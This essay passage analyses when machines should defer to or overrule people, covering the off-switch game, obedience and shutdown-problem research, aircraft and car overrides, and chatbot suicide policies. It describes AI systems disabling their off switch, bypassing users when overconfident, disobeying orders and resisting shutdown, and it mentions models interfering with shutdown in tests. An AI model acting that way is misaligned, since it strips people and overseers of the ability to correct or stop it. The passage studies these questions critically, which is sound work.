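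*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) covers the general version, in which the person may be better at recognising good actions than bad ones. If automation bias leads Nadia to approve everything the assistant suggests, she accepts every good flight but catches no bad ones. Waiting for her is then worth 8 − 4 = 4, the same as acting without her, so her working off switch adds no value.

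Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled mistakes differently. Their "noisily rational" human errs mostly when little is at stake. On one setting of their formula, Nadia would wrongly refuse the flight worth +10 about 12 per cent of the time, but would wrongly accept the one worth −20 only about 2 per cent of the time. They also assumed that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Under that assumption, Theorem 2 gives the incentive to wait as

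Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

The symbols mean the following:

- **μ** is the robot's average estimate of U, and |μ| is its size, ignoring any minus sign.
- **σ²** is the variance of that estimate, so it is larger when the robot is less certain.
- **π′(U)** is how fast the probability that she allows the action rises as the action gets better. It is zero for someone who decides by tossing a coin.
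- **C** is the event that she corrects the robot, by stopping an action it expected to be good or allowing one it expected to be bad. Pr(C) is the probability of this.

The first term is the benefit of her judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the real value of the action. The second is the loss her corrections would cause if they were random. The robot should wait when the first term is larger.

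Assuming that people rarely make serious mistakes is generous. A doctor who misses an adenoma does so because it's hard to see, not because it's unimportant, so a fixed error rate probably describes her better.

### When the machine is too sure of itself

The calculation so far used the correct probability that the flight suits Nadia. Suppose instead that the assistant is overconfident and puts this probability at 0.99 when it is really 0.8.

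| | True values | The assistant's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the flight is worth +10 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Value of acting | 4 | 9.7 |
| Value of waiting | 8 − 12e | 9.9 − 10.1e |
| Waiting is better if e is below | one third | about 2% |
| Value of waiting if e is 10% | 6.8 | 8.89 |

If Nadia makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, the assistant calculates that waiting would leave her worse off by 0.81, so it books the flight without asking. She gets something worth 4 on average instead of 6.8. The assistant's estimate of her error rate is exact, and its only goal is to benefit her. Its only fault is that it is too confident in its own guess, and because it doesn't ask, she has no chance to correct that guess by refusing.

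Building in extra doubt could remedy this, but it can also make the assistant less useful. If the assistant put the probability at 0.5 and Nadia made mistakes 35 per cent of the time, it would calculate that both acting and asking did more harm than good. It would therefore do nothing, which is worth 0, although even booking the flight without asking is worth 4. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More doubt strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

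"The Off-Switch Game" also notes a limitation of its model. The robot can learn about the person's wishes only by letting her decide, whereas a real assistant might be able to read Nadia's calendar. It could then have an incentive to disable the switch, look up the dates, and make the decision itself.

### The toddler and the competent adult

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show him a big red off switch. The car can be almost certain that it should drive safely to the preschool (σ² is small), and whether the toddler presses the switch has little to do with whether anything is wrong (π′(U) is close to zero). Under Theorem 2, Δ, the car's incentive to defer, is therefore negative. They add that this argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability,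 because it depends on the toddler's limited ability to reason.

A court applying the law on capacity would reach the same answer about both of them, but it would consider whether the toddler can understand and weigh the decision. The model's answer depends instead on how often he would get it wrong and how bad the consequences would be. The two tests give different answers for an adult who understands everything and chooses badly. The law protects her unwise decision, but the model contains no presumption that she can decide for herself. She has a high e, so under the model a sufficiently confident machine should bypass her.

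In the model's defence, U measures value by the person's own standards. By Ms B's standards, switching off her ventilator had a positive value, so her request wasn't a mistake. The model doesn't let a machine overrule people just because they have unusual values, but it does let a machine overrule people who pursue their own goals badly, which is hard paternalism if they are informed and competent.

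But the machine never observes U, so it has to estimate it. The spinal surgeon in Ms B's case also had an estimate, based on his earlier patients. A right to decide protects her when someone else is confident in a wrong estimate, and the model has no equivalent of that right.

One way to add an equivalent is to count bypassing the person as a loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a penalty for disabling the switch as a possible extension. If the overconfident assistant counted a loss of 1 for bypassing Nadia, that would outweigh the 0.81 it expected to gain, and it would ask her. But a fixed penalty would protect only her small decisions, not her most important ones. If the flight were worth +1,000 or −2,000, the expected gain would be 81, and a loss of 1 would be too small to stop the assistant from bypassing her.

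### When the machine has the wrong picture of the person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot doesn't know her preferences, but it can gradually infer them from her orders and then disobey an order that doesn't seem to serve them. The paper compares this robot with one that always obeys.

If a robot's model of a person is correct and she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot can do better by inferring her preferences than by always obeying her. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. It eventually gains the most from disobeying the most erratic people, but it also takes the longest to learn what they want, because their orders are poor evidence of it.

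The results change if the robot's model of its owner leaves out something the owner cares about. A shopping robot might take account of price and taste but not animal welfare. When its owner orders more expensive eggs that taste the same, the robot may treat the order as a mistake and buy the cheaper ones. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first, but still learned to do better than the always-obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward a model that is too complex rather than too simple.

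They found that misjudging how error-prone the person is can do less damage. One common method infers whichever preferences make her orders most likely, and it led to the same actions even when the robot was wrong about her error rate. The method that was best in theory didn't have this protection.

Milli and colleagues also tested a way for the robot to detect when its model is missing something. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks whether its model can explain each one taken separately. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't.

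They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. This is closer to the legal presumption of capacity than the off-switch game is, since the robot starts by accepting the person's decisions, but the robot still judges when to stop accepting them. The simulated owners had randomly generated preferences and made mistakes according to a formula, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would with real people.

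### People who can't rank their options

Later work made the human in the off-switch game more realistic. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had the robot learn from comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter a cook prefers in a risotto. The cook is boundedly rational, so she may pick the wrong amount when the two are almost equally good. The robot has a reason to defer to her only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even then she may be so unreliable that asking her doesn't help.

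Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's preferences from 30 imperfect comparisons. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of those preferences never deferred to the person, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. The researchers conclude that designers shouldn't rely on models that make predictions without measuring their uncertainty. That follows if the robot decides whether to ask by calculating expected value, but a designer could instead program it to ask before every purchase, whatever it calculates.

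Asking may also carry a penalty, if only because it interrupts people. If the penalty for asking Nadia about the flight were 1, asking would be worthwhile only if e were below a quarter instead of a third. For the overconfident assistant, any penalty above 0.2 would rule out asking even if Nadia never made mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value their off switch not to penalise the robot for asking, though that may be hard when it asks often.

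In a sequel, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) considered people whose values conflict. Suppose a man has two job offers, one with better pay and one nearer his elderly mother. He can't say that either is better overall, but if he has to choose, he might give more weight to money on Monday and to his mother on Thursday. The robot sees him reverse his choice and treats him as unreliable, although he has made no mistake. If it is also certain about what he wants, it will never defer to him.

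They solve this by letting him say that he can't rank the options. They point out that companies training chatbots on human preferences usually don't allow this, because people have to choose between two answers. The same confusion arose in Ms B's case, when her hospital treated her mixed feelings as a reason to doubt that she could decide.

How useful deferring is also depends on what the robot proposes. Benavoli and colleagues describe a "corporate" strategy, in which the robot proposes whatever the person is most likely to approve instead of whatever would help her most. They note that companies that charge for use earn more when people use their systems often. A robot following this strategy could ask permission every time and still serve her badly. In the ratings that Sharma and colleagues examined, users often approved of conversations that risked disempowering them, which points to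 the same danger.

### Putting the instruction to stop first

The sequel also offers a way to avoid the problem that arises when the penalty for bypassing someone is fixed. Benavoli and colleagues first imagine a robot that gets a bonus for obeying an instruction to shut down or stay on. The bonus has to be larger than anything the robot could gain by disobeying, but that possible gain grows with the number of tasks it has left, so no fixed bonus is always large enough. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus a good result is no larger than infinity plus a bad one, so the robot could no longer tell good work from bad.

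They propose giving the instruction lexical priority, which works like alphabetical order. A dictionary sorts words by their first letters and uses the second letters only to break ties. Similarly, the robot ranks its options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers how well they perform the task only to break ties. It therefore stops when someone tells it to, however much it could achieve by carrying on.

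They think designers should build this priority in, because a robot may not learn it from examples. If the training data records whether people preferred the robot to shut down, but not whether they had asked it to, the robot will learn whichever preference was more common. It might then try to stay on when someone wants it off, or shut itself down when someone wants it on.

Lexical priority protects a competent adult much better than a fixed penalty does, because the machine no longer weighs her instruction to stop against its estimate of her interests. But it would give the toddler's instruction the same protection, so somebody would have to decide beforehand whose instructions count. Testing each person's capacity would be fairer than estimating how often each person is wrong. The proposal also covers only instructions about shutdown, so it wouldn't stop the assistant from booking a flight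 before Nadia knew about it.

### How much the shutdown problem proves

All these models assume that the robot is trying to do what is best for the person, but many researchers worry about machines that aren't. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines arguments that it would be hard to build a capable system that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He concludes that these arguments need substantial further assumptions and evidence.

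One argument is that staying on helps a system achieve almost any goal, so most systems will resist being switched off. Thorstad replies that a system may have several goals, possibly including respect for human preferences. A catastrophe would also defeat many goals, including any that depend on people being alive. The argument therefore needs a premise about which goals the system has and how it weighs them. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, but Thorstad considers the evidence available by June 2026 too limited to show that future systems would do so when a catastrophe was at stake.

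Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, a system that prefers what will happen if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad objects that this describes a system nobody has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop gives a system evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, much as Nadia's refusal is evidence that the flight is bad. A system designed to respect people's wishes might also rank disobeying a request below obeying it, even if the results were otherwise the same.

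Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed that systems would probably avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations if they were equally likely to have learned any of the goals that fit their training. Thorstad finds that assumption implausible because current models generalise from what they have learned. For example, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training never mentioned albino snakes.

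Thorstad's objections weaken the case that shutdown will be difficult, but they don't show that it will be easy. A system might give human wishes little weight, or misunderstand why someone wants it to stop. He also notes that the philosopher Sven Neth has challenged the off-switch game's solution.

The answer affects how much performance designers should give up for safety. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained systems to have no preference about how long they keep running, so that they would have no reason to resist shutdown. The systems move around a grid collecting coins, and can press a button to postpone the end of the game. In Thorstad's example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the system presses the button. A trained system chooses between the shorter and longer games at random, even if the longer one offers far more coins. Thorstad calls the lost coins a safety tax, and doubts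 that designers should accept it without better evidence that systems would resist shutdown.

However, respect for human wishes, which Thorstad's replies rely heavily on, doesn't guarantee that a machine will let people decide in less dramatic cases. The overconfident assistant booked the flight without asking, even though its only goal was to give Nadia what she wanted. She hadn't told it to stop because she didn't know there was anything to stop.

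## Machines that overrule their users: aircraft, cars and chat assistants

Nadia's assistant served her badly by acting without asking, but a fighter pilot who has fainted would die if his aircraft waited for his answer. Engineers have to choose in advance whether to risk a machine acting without asking or waiting too long for an answer, and they have chosen differently for fighter jets, airliners, cars and chatbots.

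### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

High-speed turns can make a fighter pilot faint, and a pilot who stays conscious may be too disoriented or too focused on a target to notice the ground approaching. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, with the US Air Force and NASA to prevent these crashes.

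The software compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the system.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so the lower one may be older. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of these pilots, a trainee from an allied country who fainted in an F-16. The numbers are small but good evidence, because an unconscious pilot diving at the ground was very unlikely to save himself. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of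 such crashes is an estimate and deserves less weight.

Neither count includes false alarms, and a needless pull-up in combat could get a pilot killed. One design rule from Air Combat Command, a branch of the US Air Force, is that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Waiting until the last moment helps prevent needless pull-ups, because a pilot who is flying low on purpose will normally have turned away by then. A pilot who hasn't turned away has probably fainted or hasn't seen the ground.

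This override is about as easy to justify as Mill's rescue at the unsafe bridge. The pilot either can't make a decision or doesn't know what he is flying towards, and he almost certainly doesn't want to hit it. The manoeuvre lasts seconds, and a conscious pilot who disagrees can cancel it.

### Software that fought the pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tend to push its nose up when it is already climbing steeply. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. On both flights, MCAS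 repeatedly pushed the nose down and the aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The pilots could interrupt MCAS with switches on the control wheel, though it started again seconds later, or use two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moved the stabiliser. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and nobody had told the Lion Air crew about it. Pilots had received a warning by the time of the second crash. The Ethiopian Airlines crew used the cutout switches, but their aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand.

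An off switch was therefore not enough. The Lion Air crew lacked the knowledge to use theirs, and the Ethiopian Airlines crew used theirs too late for it to make them safe.

Boeing built MCAS to make the new aircraft handle like the old one, not to correct bad decisions by pilots. But when the sensor failed, the software overrode pilots who were right, based on a reading that a second sensor could have contradicted. A milder design was possible, as Boeing's revised version shows. It compares two sensors, pushes the nose down only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and never pushes so hard that the pilots can't overcome it by pulling back.

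### An airliner that obeyed its pilot

In March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit during the flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. His co-pilot, who had hidden a serious mental illness from the airline, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The aircraft flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. An alarm warned of the approaching ground, but it could not turn the aircraft away.

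The captain couldn't get back into the cockpit. The door had an emergency code, but the co-pilot was inside and could block it. Aircraft had doors like this because of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the hijackers came from the cabin. Whoever was in the cockpit therefore had the final say over who could enter.

Overriding him would have been easy to justify, because he was about to kill 149 other people. Nobody would have needed to show that he lacked capacity or that surviving was in his own interests.

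The 737 MAX crashes suggest that pilots must be able to overrule the software, while the crash of Flight 9525 suggests that software must sometimes overrule the pilot. Putting a system like Auto GCAS in every airliner wouldn't meet both needs. The co-pilot of Flight 9525 would have cancelled it if he could, and if pilots couldn't cancel it, a false reading might leave a competent crew with no way to save the aircraft.

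Sensors fail fairly often, and very few airline pilots have ever crashed on purpose, so there is good reason to leave the final decision to the crew, though not necessarily to one pilot. An airliner's software could block a descent into a mountain unless both pilots confirmed it, but this might be fatal if one pilot had collapsed and the other had to make an emergency landing. After the crash, European regulators recommended a simpler remedy, which was for airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. This makes it more likely that someone can stop a dangerous pilot, without letting software overrule the crew.

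### Speed limits that drivers can override

Drivers also endanger other people, but European law lets them override the system meant to slow them down. Every new car sold in the EU since 2024 has needed intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and responds when the car reaches it. *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), explains which types of system carmakers can choose. ETSC, which campaigns for safer roads, considers the most effective type to be one that cuts engine power at the limit, which the driver can override by pressing the accelerator further. Whatever type a carmaker chooses, the driver must be able to override it and to switch it off for the current journey.

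Mill's harm principle would allow a speed limiter that drivers can't override, since speeding puts other people at risk. The argument for an override is that the car may get the limit wrong. If it reads a 30 sign on a side road while travelling on a motorway, a driver who can't override it may be stuck at low speed in front of a lorry. With an override, she only has to press the accelerator. However, a driver determined to speed can then ignore the system altogether.

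The European Union (2023) requires manufacturers to report how much people drive with a car's speed-limit system switched on, how much they drive while overriding the "perceived speed limits", and how long they leave the system on before switching it off. These figures can show whether drivers tolerate the system, but not why they override it. A high rate of overrides could mean that the cars often misread signs or that drivers often choose to speed.

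### Breath tests before the engine starts

An alcohol interlock is much stricter. *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving* explains that the driver breathes into a device, and the car starts only if her estimated blood alcohol level is below a set limit. The device requires further samples during the journey, and she can't cancel these tests. It gives her a stated time to stop somewhere safe and provide a sample, and turns the engine off if she doesn't.

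Two reviews that pooled earlier studies found that alcohol interlocks cut reoffending by about 64 per cent while they were in the car, according to *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*. All but one of the evaluations found that the benefit ended once the device was removed. Only 10 to 20 per cent of offenders chose an interlock over a short licence suspension, so those who did may have been unusually willing to change, which could make the device seem more effective than it is.

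Comparisons between American states avoid some of this problem because they cover all drivers, including offenders who refused an interlock. *Motor Vehicle Safety* cites research covering 2001 to 2019, in which states that required interlocks for everyone convicted of drink-driving had 26 per cent fewer drivers over the legal limit in fatal crashes than states with no such law. The difference was 9 per cent where the law covered only repeat offenders. States with strict laws may also have policed drink-driving harder, so interlocks may not explain the whole difference.

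The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving gives a larger number in *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026), which counts how often interlocks stopped a drunk driver from setting off. Most drunk journeys don't end in a crash, so that count is a poor guide to how many lives the devices saved.

Letting an interlock overrule convicted drivers is justified because they have already endangered other people, a court has established this, and the restriction can end on a fixed date. When someone chooses to put an interlock in her own car, the justification is instead that she bound herself in advance, as Nadia did with her spending lock.

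### The American plan to test every driver

In November 2021, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require technology in all new cars that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The technology has to work passively, without the driver having to blow into a device. A car might measure alcohol in the air or through a touch sensor, or infer impairment from the driver's eyes and steering.

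The final rule was due within three years, with a possible extension of up to three more. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, gives no date for the rule. NHTSA found no production technology that could passively measure whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit, and called the error rate near the limit unacceptably high.

Politicians still disagree about the plan. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against blocking money for it, according to CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers. In June, a House committee approved a spending bill that would block money for developing the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule by October, according to The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), an opinion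 column critical of the mandate.

NHTSA warns that even a system that detects impaired drivers with 99.9 per cent accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of errors a year, because Americans make about 227 billion driving trips annually. If every car had the system and it misjudged one sober trip in a thousand, it would wrongly block or limit about 227 million trips a year. NHTSA's range may be lower because the rule would cover only new cars at first. NHTSA also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. On these figures, the system would block or limit almost two sober trips for every drunk one.

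But crashes involving a driver over the alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30 per cent of all road deaths in the United States. If a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy prevented all those deaths, it would wrongly stop about 18,000 trips for each life it saved. A person who drives three times a day would lose roughly one trip a year, which many people would accept. At 99 per cent accuracy, the same person would lose about eleven, and NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come close to 99.9 per cent.

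The average also doesn't show whom the errors would affect. A camera might repeatedly mistake the same woman's drooping eyelid for drunkenness, and one of the blocked trips might be her escape from a violent partner. Errors close to the legal limit matter less, because a driver just under it is hardly safer than one just over. A fair test would therefore report separately how often the technology stops people who have drunk nothing.

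How the car intervenes also matters. Keeping a car parked is fairly safe, but NHTSA warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious consequences. An interlock gives the driver time to pull over, and a passive system would need to do something similar.

The reason for interfering is as strong as it is for convicted drivers, because drunk drivers kill other people whether or not they have been caught before. But the evidence about each driver is much weaker. A court has already found that a driver ordered to use an interlock drove drunk, whereas the mandate would rely on a sensor's reading of someone who has probably done nothing wrong. Until the sensors are far better, warning drivers is easier to defend than disabling their cars.

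### Adults at risk of suicide

A chatbot can't physically stop a user who says she wants to kill herself, but it can refuse to help, direct her to a crisis line, or alert someone else. Only the alert is likely to override her decision, because police officers may come to her home and take her to hospital against her will. A refusal leaves her all her other options, and she can ignore the crisis line's number.

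The developers' published rules roughly follow this difference. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its model Claude to behave. Under it, Claude should generally err on the side of an adult's autonomy if she wants help with something legal that endangers only herself. But Claude should point people to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if the business that runs the service has instructed it otherwise. In December 2025, Anthropic described a classifier, a program that scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and, if it finds them, shows a banner with sources of help.

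OpenAI said in August 2025 that it trains ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to professional help. It said its reviewers might tell the police if they found an imminent threat of serious violence against someone else, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, to respect users' privacy.

OpenAI thus drew its line almost exactly where Mill drew his, between harm to others and harm to oneself. That line may be wrong for suicide. Ms B had thought about her decision for months, and several psychiatrists had assessed her, but someone writing to a chatbot at night may be in a crisis that will pass. Soft paternalists would hold that person back until it does. However, a chatbot can't examine the person, and the messages may not make clear whether they describe a plan, a memory or a character in a novel.

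False alarms limit what a company can reasonably do about this. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is at serious risk in a given week, and that a classifier correctly identifies 99 per cent of those at risk and 99 per cent of those who aren't. Among a million users, it would flag 990 of the 1,000 at risk and 9,990 of the others, so only about one flagged user in eleven would be at serious risk.

A banner does little harm, even if ten people see a phone number they don't need for each person who needs it. Police visits with the same rate of false alarms would be much harder to defend, and frightened users might stop telling the chatbot anything. A trained person should therefore review a case before anyone raises an alarm. Judging a real system would require knowing how many false alarms it raised, how many cases it missed, and what happened to people after an alert.

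Getting users' consent beforehand would help more. OpenAI said in the same August post that it was considering letting users choose someone ChatGPT could contact in a severe case. If a user names her brother while she is well, she has authorised the alert herself, and he is far less likely than a police officer to frighten her.

### Users under 18

The rules for minors are stricter. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT would help an adult write a story depicting a suicide, but would not discuss suicide with a teenager even for creative writing. He wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults and closes accounts it finds belong to minors.

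There are good reasons to treat a 14-year-old differently from an adult. Her parents already have a duty to protect her and the authority to make some decisions for her, so an alert goes to people who are entitled to act. She is also less likely to have the experience to recognise that a crisis will pass. But some 17-year-olds can weigh a decision as well as an adult, and some teenagers are in danger from their parents. If a girl has told a chatbot that her father hits her, the alert needs to go to someone else. Even when it is safe to alert the parents, a reviewer can tell them that their son is at risk without sending them everything he wrote about his sexuality.

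A chatbot's refusal to discuss suicide at all may also backfire. A teenager worried about a friend needs to be able to ask what to do, and one in danger herself may go to a less careful chatbot if the first one changes the subject.

These rules depend on knowing a user's age. Altman wrote that OpenAI would estimate it from how people used ChatGPT and treat doubtful cases as minors. Children mistaken for adults lose the protection, and adults mistaken for teenagers lose some freedom and privacy, which they may have to show identification to regain. Erring towards the stricter rules makes sense when an adult only gets a more cautious answer, but less sense when it leads to a phone call to that adult's parents.

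### Whether a machine can be paternalistic

On Dworkin's definition, a paternalist has to believe that he is doing the other person good, and a chatbot may not believe anything. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, argues that machines can be paternalistic all the same. He draws four conditions from Dworkin's definition:

- **Intention:** an app has none, but it does behave in a goal-directed way.
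- **An idea of the user's good:** an app behaves as if it had one, because its programmers have given it measurable targets for health.
- **Interference with liberty or autonomy:** an app can steer what people choose, and if it controls other devices, it can physically stop them. Kühler imagined a car that refuses to start for a drunk driver, which is what Congress had ordered by the end of that year.
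- **Lack of consent:** people agree to use an app, but not necessarily to everything it does.

The last condition is the most useful. Kühler imagines a meal-planning app that leaves out certain foods because the user's data suggest an intolerance she doesn't know about. She agreed to get suggestions, but she can't have consented to an omission she has never heard of. If the app told her about the intolerance, it would help her decide for herself.

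One of Kühler's reviewers objected that when a health insurer makes its customers use an app, the insurer is the paternalist, not the app. Kühler compares the app to a girl whose parents have told her to look after her younger brother. She is being paternalistic when she stops him from climbing a tree, even though her parents may be too. But the girl can explain herself and take some of the blame, whereas Kühler accepts that an app can't defend its own idea of health. So even if a machine can be paternalistic, a person or company still has to justify what the machine does.

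Kühler also separates weak paternalism, which interferes only with how people pursue their goals, from strong paternalism, which interferes with the goals themselves. A friend who orders you a taxi because she thinks the bus will make you late for a concert is being weakly paternalistic. If she keeps you at home because she thinks the concert is a waste of time, her paternalism is strong. In Kühler's view, health apps fit neither description, because they are designed only to promote health and can't detect whether the user wants it for its own sake or as a means to something else. A runner training through an injury for her last Olympics may have decided that the medal matters more than her knee, but an app that keeps prompting her to rest can't take that decision into account.

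### AI that promotes flourishing

Some researchers want AI to do more of this kind of steering, provided that users choose the direction. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) complain that work on making AI behave well has concentrated on preventing harm. They compare it to psychology when researchers studied what makes people ill but not yet what makes a life go well. They want systems that remain safe but also actively support human flourishing, including health, meaning, character and close relationships. Some of the group work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, where they could influence real products.

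They recognise the danger of paternalism, since a system could push everyone towards hidden values and present this as kindness. They therefore distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. People should be able to choose a chatbot that just follows instructions or one that challenges them.

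They have a real problem to solve, since Sharma and colleagues found that people often like answers that risk disempowering them. But the distinction depends on what counts as consent. A user who ticks a box marked "support my wellbeing" has authorised very little in particular. If the chatbot then discourages her from leaving a secure job to become a painter, it relies on a judgement about security and art that she never made. Kühler's objection to the meal planner also applies here. For her to have consented to its guidance, the chatbot would have to tell her which goal it was serving and let her change it.

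Laukkonen and colleagues also want communities to be able to choose their systems' goals. That would protect a religious town from values chosen in California, but a teenager there who no longer believes would still be subject to goals chosen by her neighbours.

### Machines that refuse and give reasons

An assistant that disagrees with its user can also say so openly and refuse. The position paper *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that useful machines sometimes have to refuse, but should give their reasons and, in many cases, let the user insist. It also proposes which refusals a user may override. The table's examples come from this paper.

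| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | There is no food in the house for a sandwich | No |
| Danger to the user | A medical robot objects to a surgical approach that the surgeon thinks necessary | Yes |
| Danger to others nearby | An industrial robot would put other workers at risk | No |
| Danger to the machine | A passenger tells a robot taxi to drive off-road | In an emergency |
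| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | A passenger wants an illegal U-turn on an empty street | Yes |
| Inefficiency | Another robot is due to clean up the spill | In an emergency |

Most of this fits the grounds for overriding a person's decision. Slavkovik and colleagues let people take risks with their own safety, but not with that of workers who haven't agreed to it. By requiring a reason, they also give the user a chance to correct the machine, which she never got from MCAS or from the meal planner. (The surgeon is an odd example of danger to the user, since the patient faces the risk and should have the final say.)

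In one case that Slavkovik and colleagues discuss, a blind woman tells her robot guide dog to cross the road, and it refuses because a driver is running the red light. They say that she should have no power to overrule it, which doesn't quite fit the table, because the table lets users accept a danger to themselves. Mill's bridge example resolves this. She doesn't know about the car, so the robot should hold her back and tell her, and by the time she has understood, the car will probably have passed.

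The rule about unethical and illegal tasks is harder to accept. Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user insist as long as she understands which rule she is breaking and accepts liability for it. That seems reasonable for a passenger who needs to turn round to reach a hospital, but another of their examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. Under this rule, its owner could order it to send them anyway. The recipients, like the workers beside the industrial robot, have no chance to consent, and the owner's promise to accept liability does little for a pensioner who has lost her savings and can't find out who took them.

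## Human control of automated decisions and the choices of the people affected

The pensioner who lost her savings to a phishing email had no control over the assistant that sent it, and giving its owner a better override wouldn't have helped her. Even when no crime is involved, a loan officer, judge or hospital manager may be able to overrule the software while the person whose loan, liberty or treatment is at stake can't.

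### When someone else holds the override

Companies and public bodies often promise that a human will stay in control of automated decisions. The argument that this isn't enough to protect the person affected runs as follows:

1. Control over a decision protects a person's autonomy only if she exercises it herself, or if whoever exercises it has to answer to her.
2. The person who can override an automated decision is often an official, doctor or manager, while its effects fall on someone else.
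3. Being able to override a machine doesn't make that person answerable to her.
4. So human control does not by itself protect her autonomy.

Human control of an automated decision can help the person affected even when no one answers to her, but it protects her only if someone does. Suppose a loan officer notices that the software has confused a woman who wants to open a shop with a bankrupt of the same name, and approves her loan. She now has an option she lacked before, so her agency has grown, although she controlled nothing. But she was lucky that he looked. She couldn't have relied on him to correct the mistake, and the same power would have let him reject her after the software had approved her.

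A bank is entitled to decide whether to lend its own money, so the applicant can demand less than Ms B, whose doctors were wrong to keep her on the ventilator because that decision belonged to her. But the applicant's autonomy is still at stake, because she has to run her own life around the bank's decision. She can reasonably ask to know that software scored her, to correct a false record, and to give a reason that the software didn't consider. Laitinen and Sahlgren would add that recognition by other people is itself part of autonomy, so a bank wrongs her if it refuses to hear her explanation, even if its score is correct.

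In many cases, one person can override an automated system and another bears the effects. Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the power to stop a system to whoever oversees it. Sometimes nobody near the person affected has that power. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in Tanzania, where radiologists are scarce. Patients don't learn that software has read their X-ray, and they have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the result before the clinic sends them home. Brown and Yamoah rely on documents about these programmes and note that nobody has systematically studied what patients in the region understand about the programmes.

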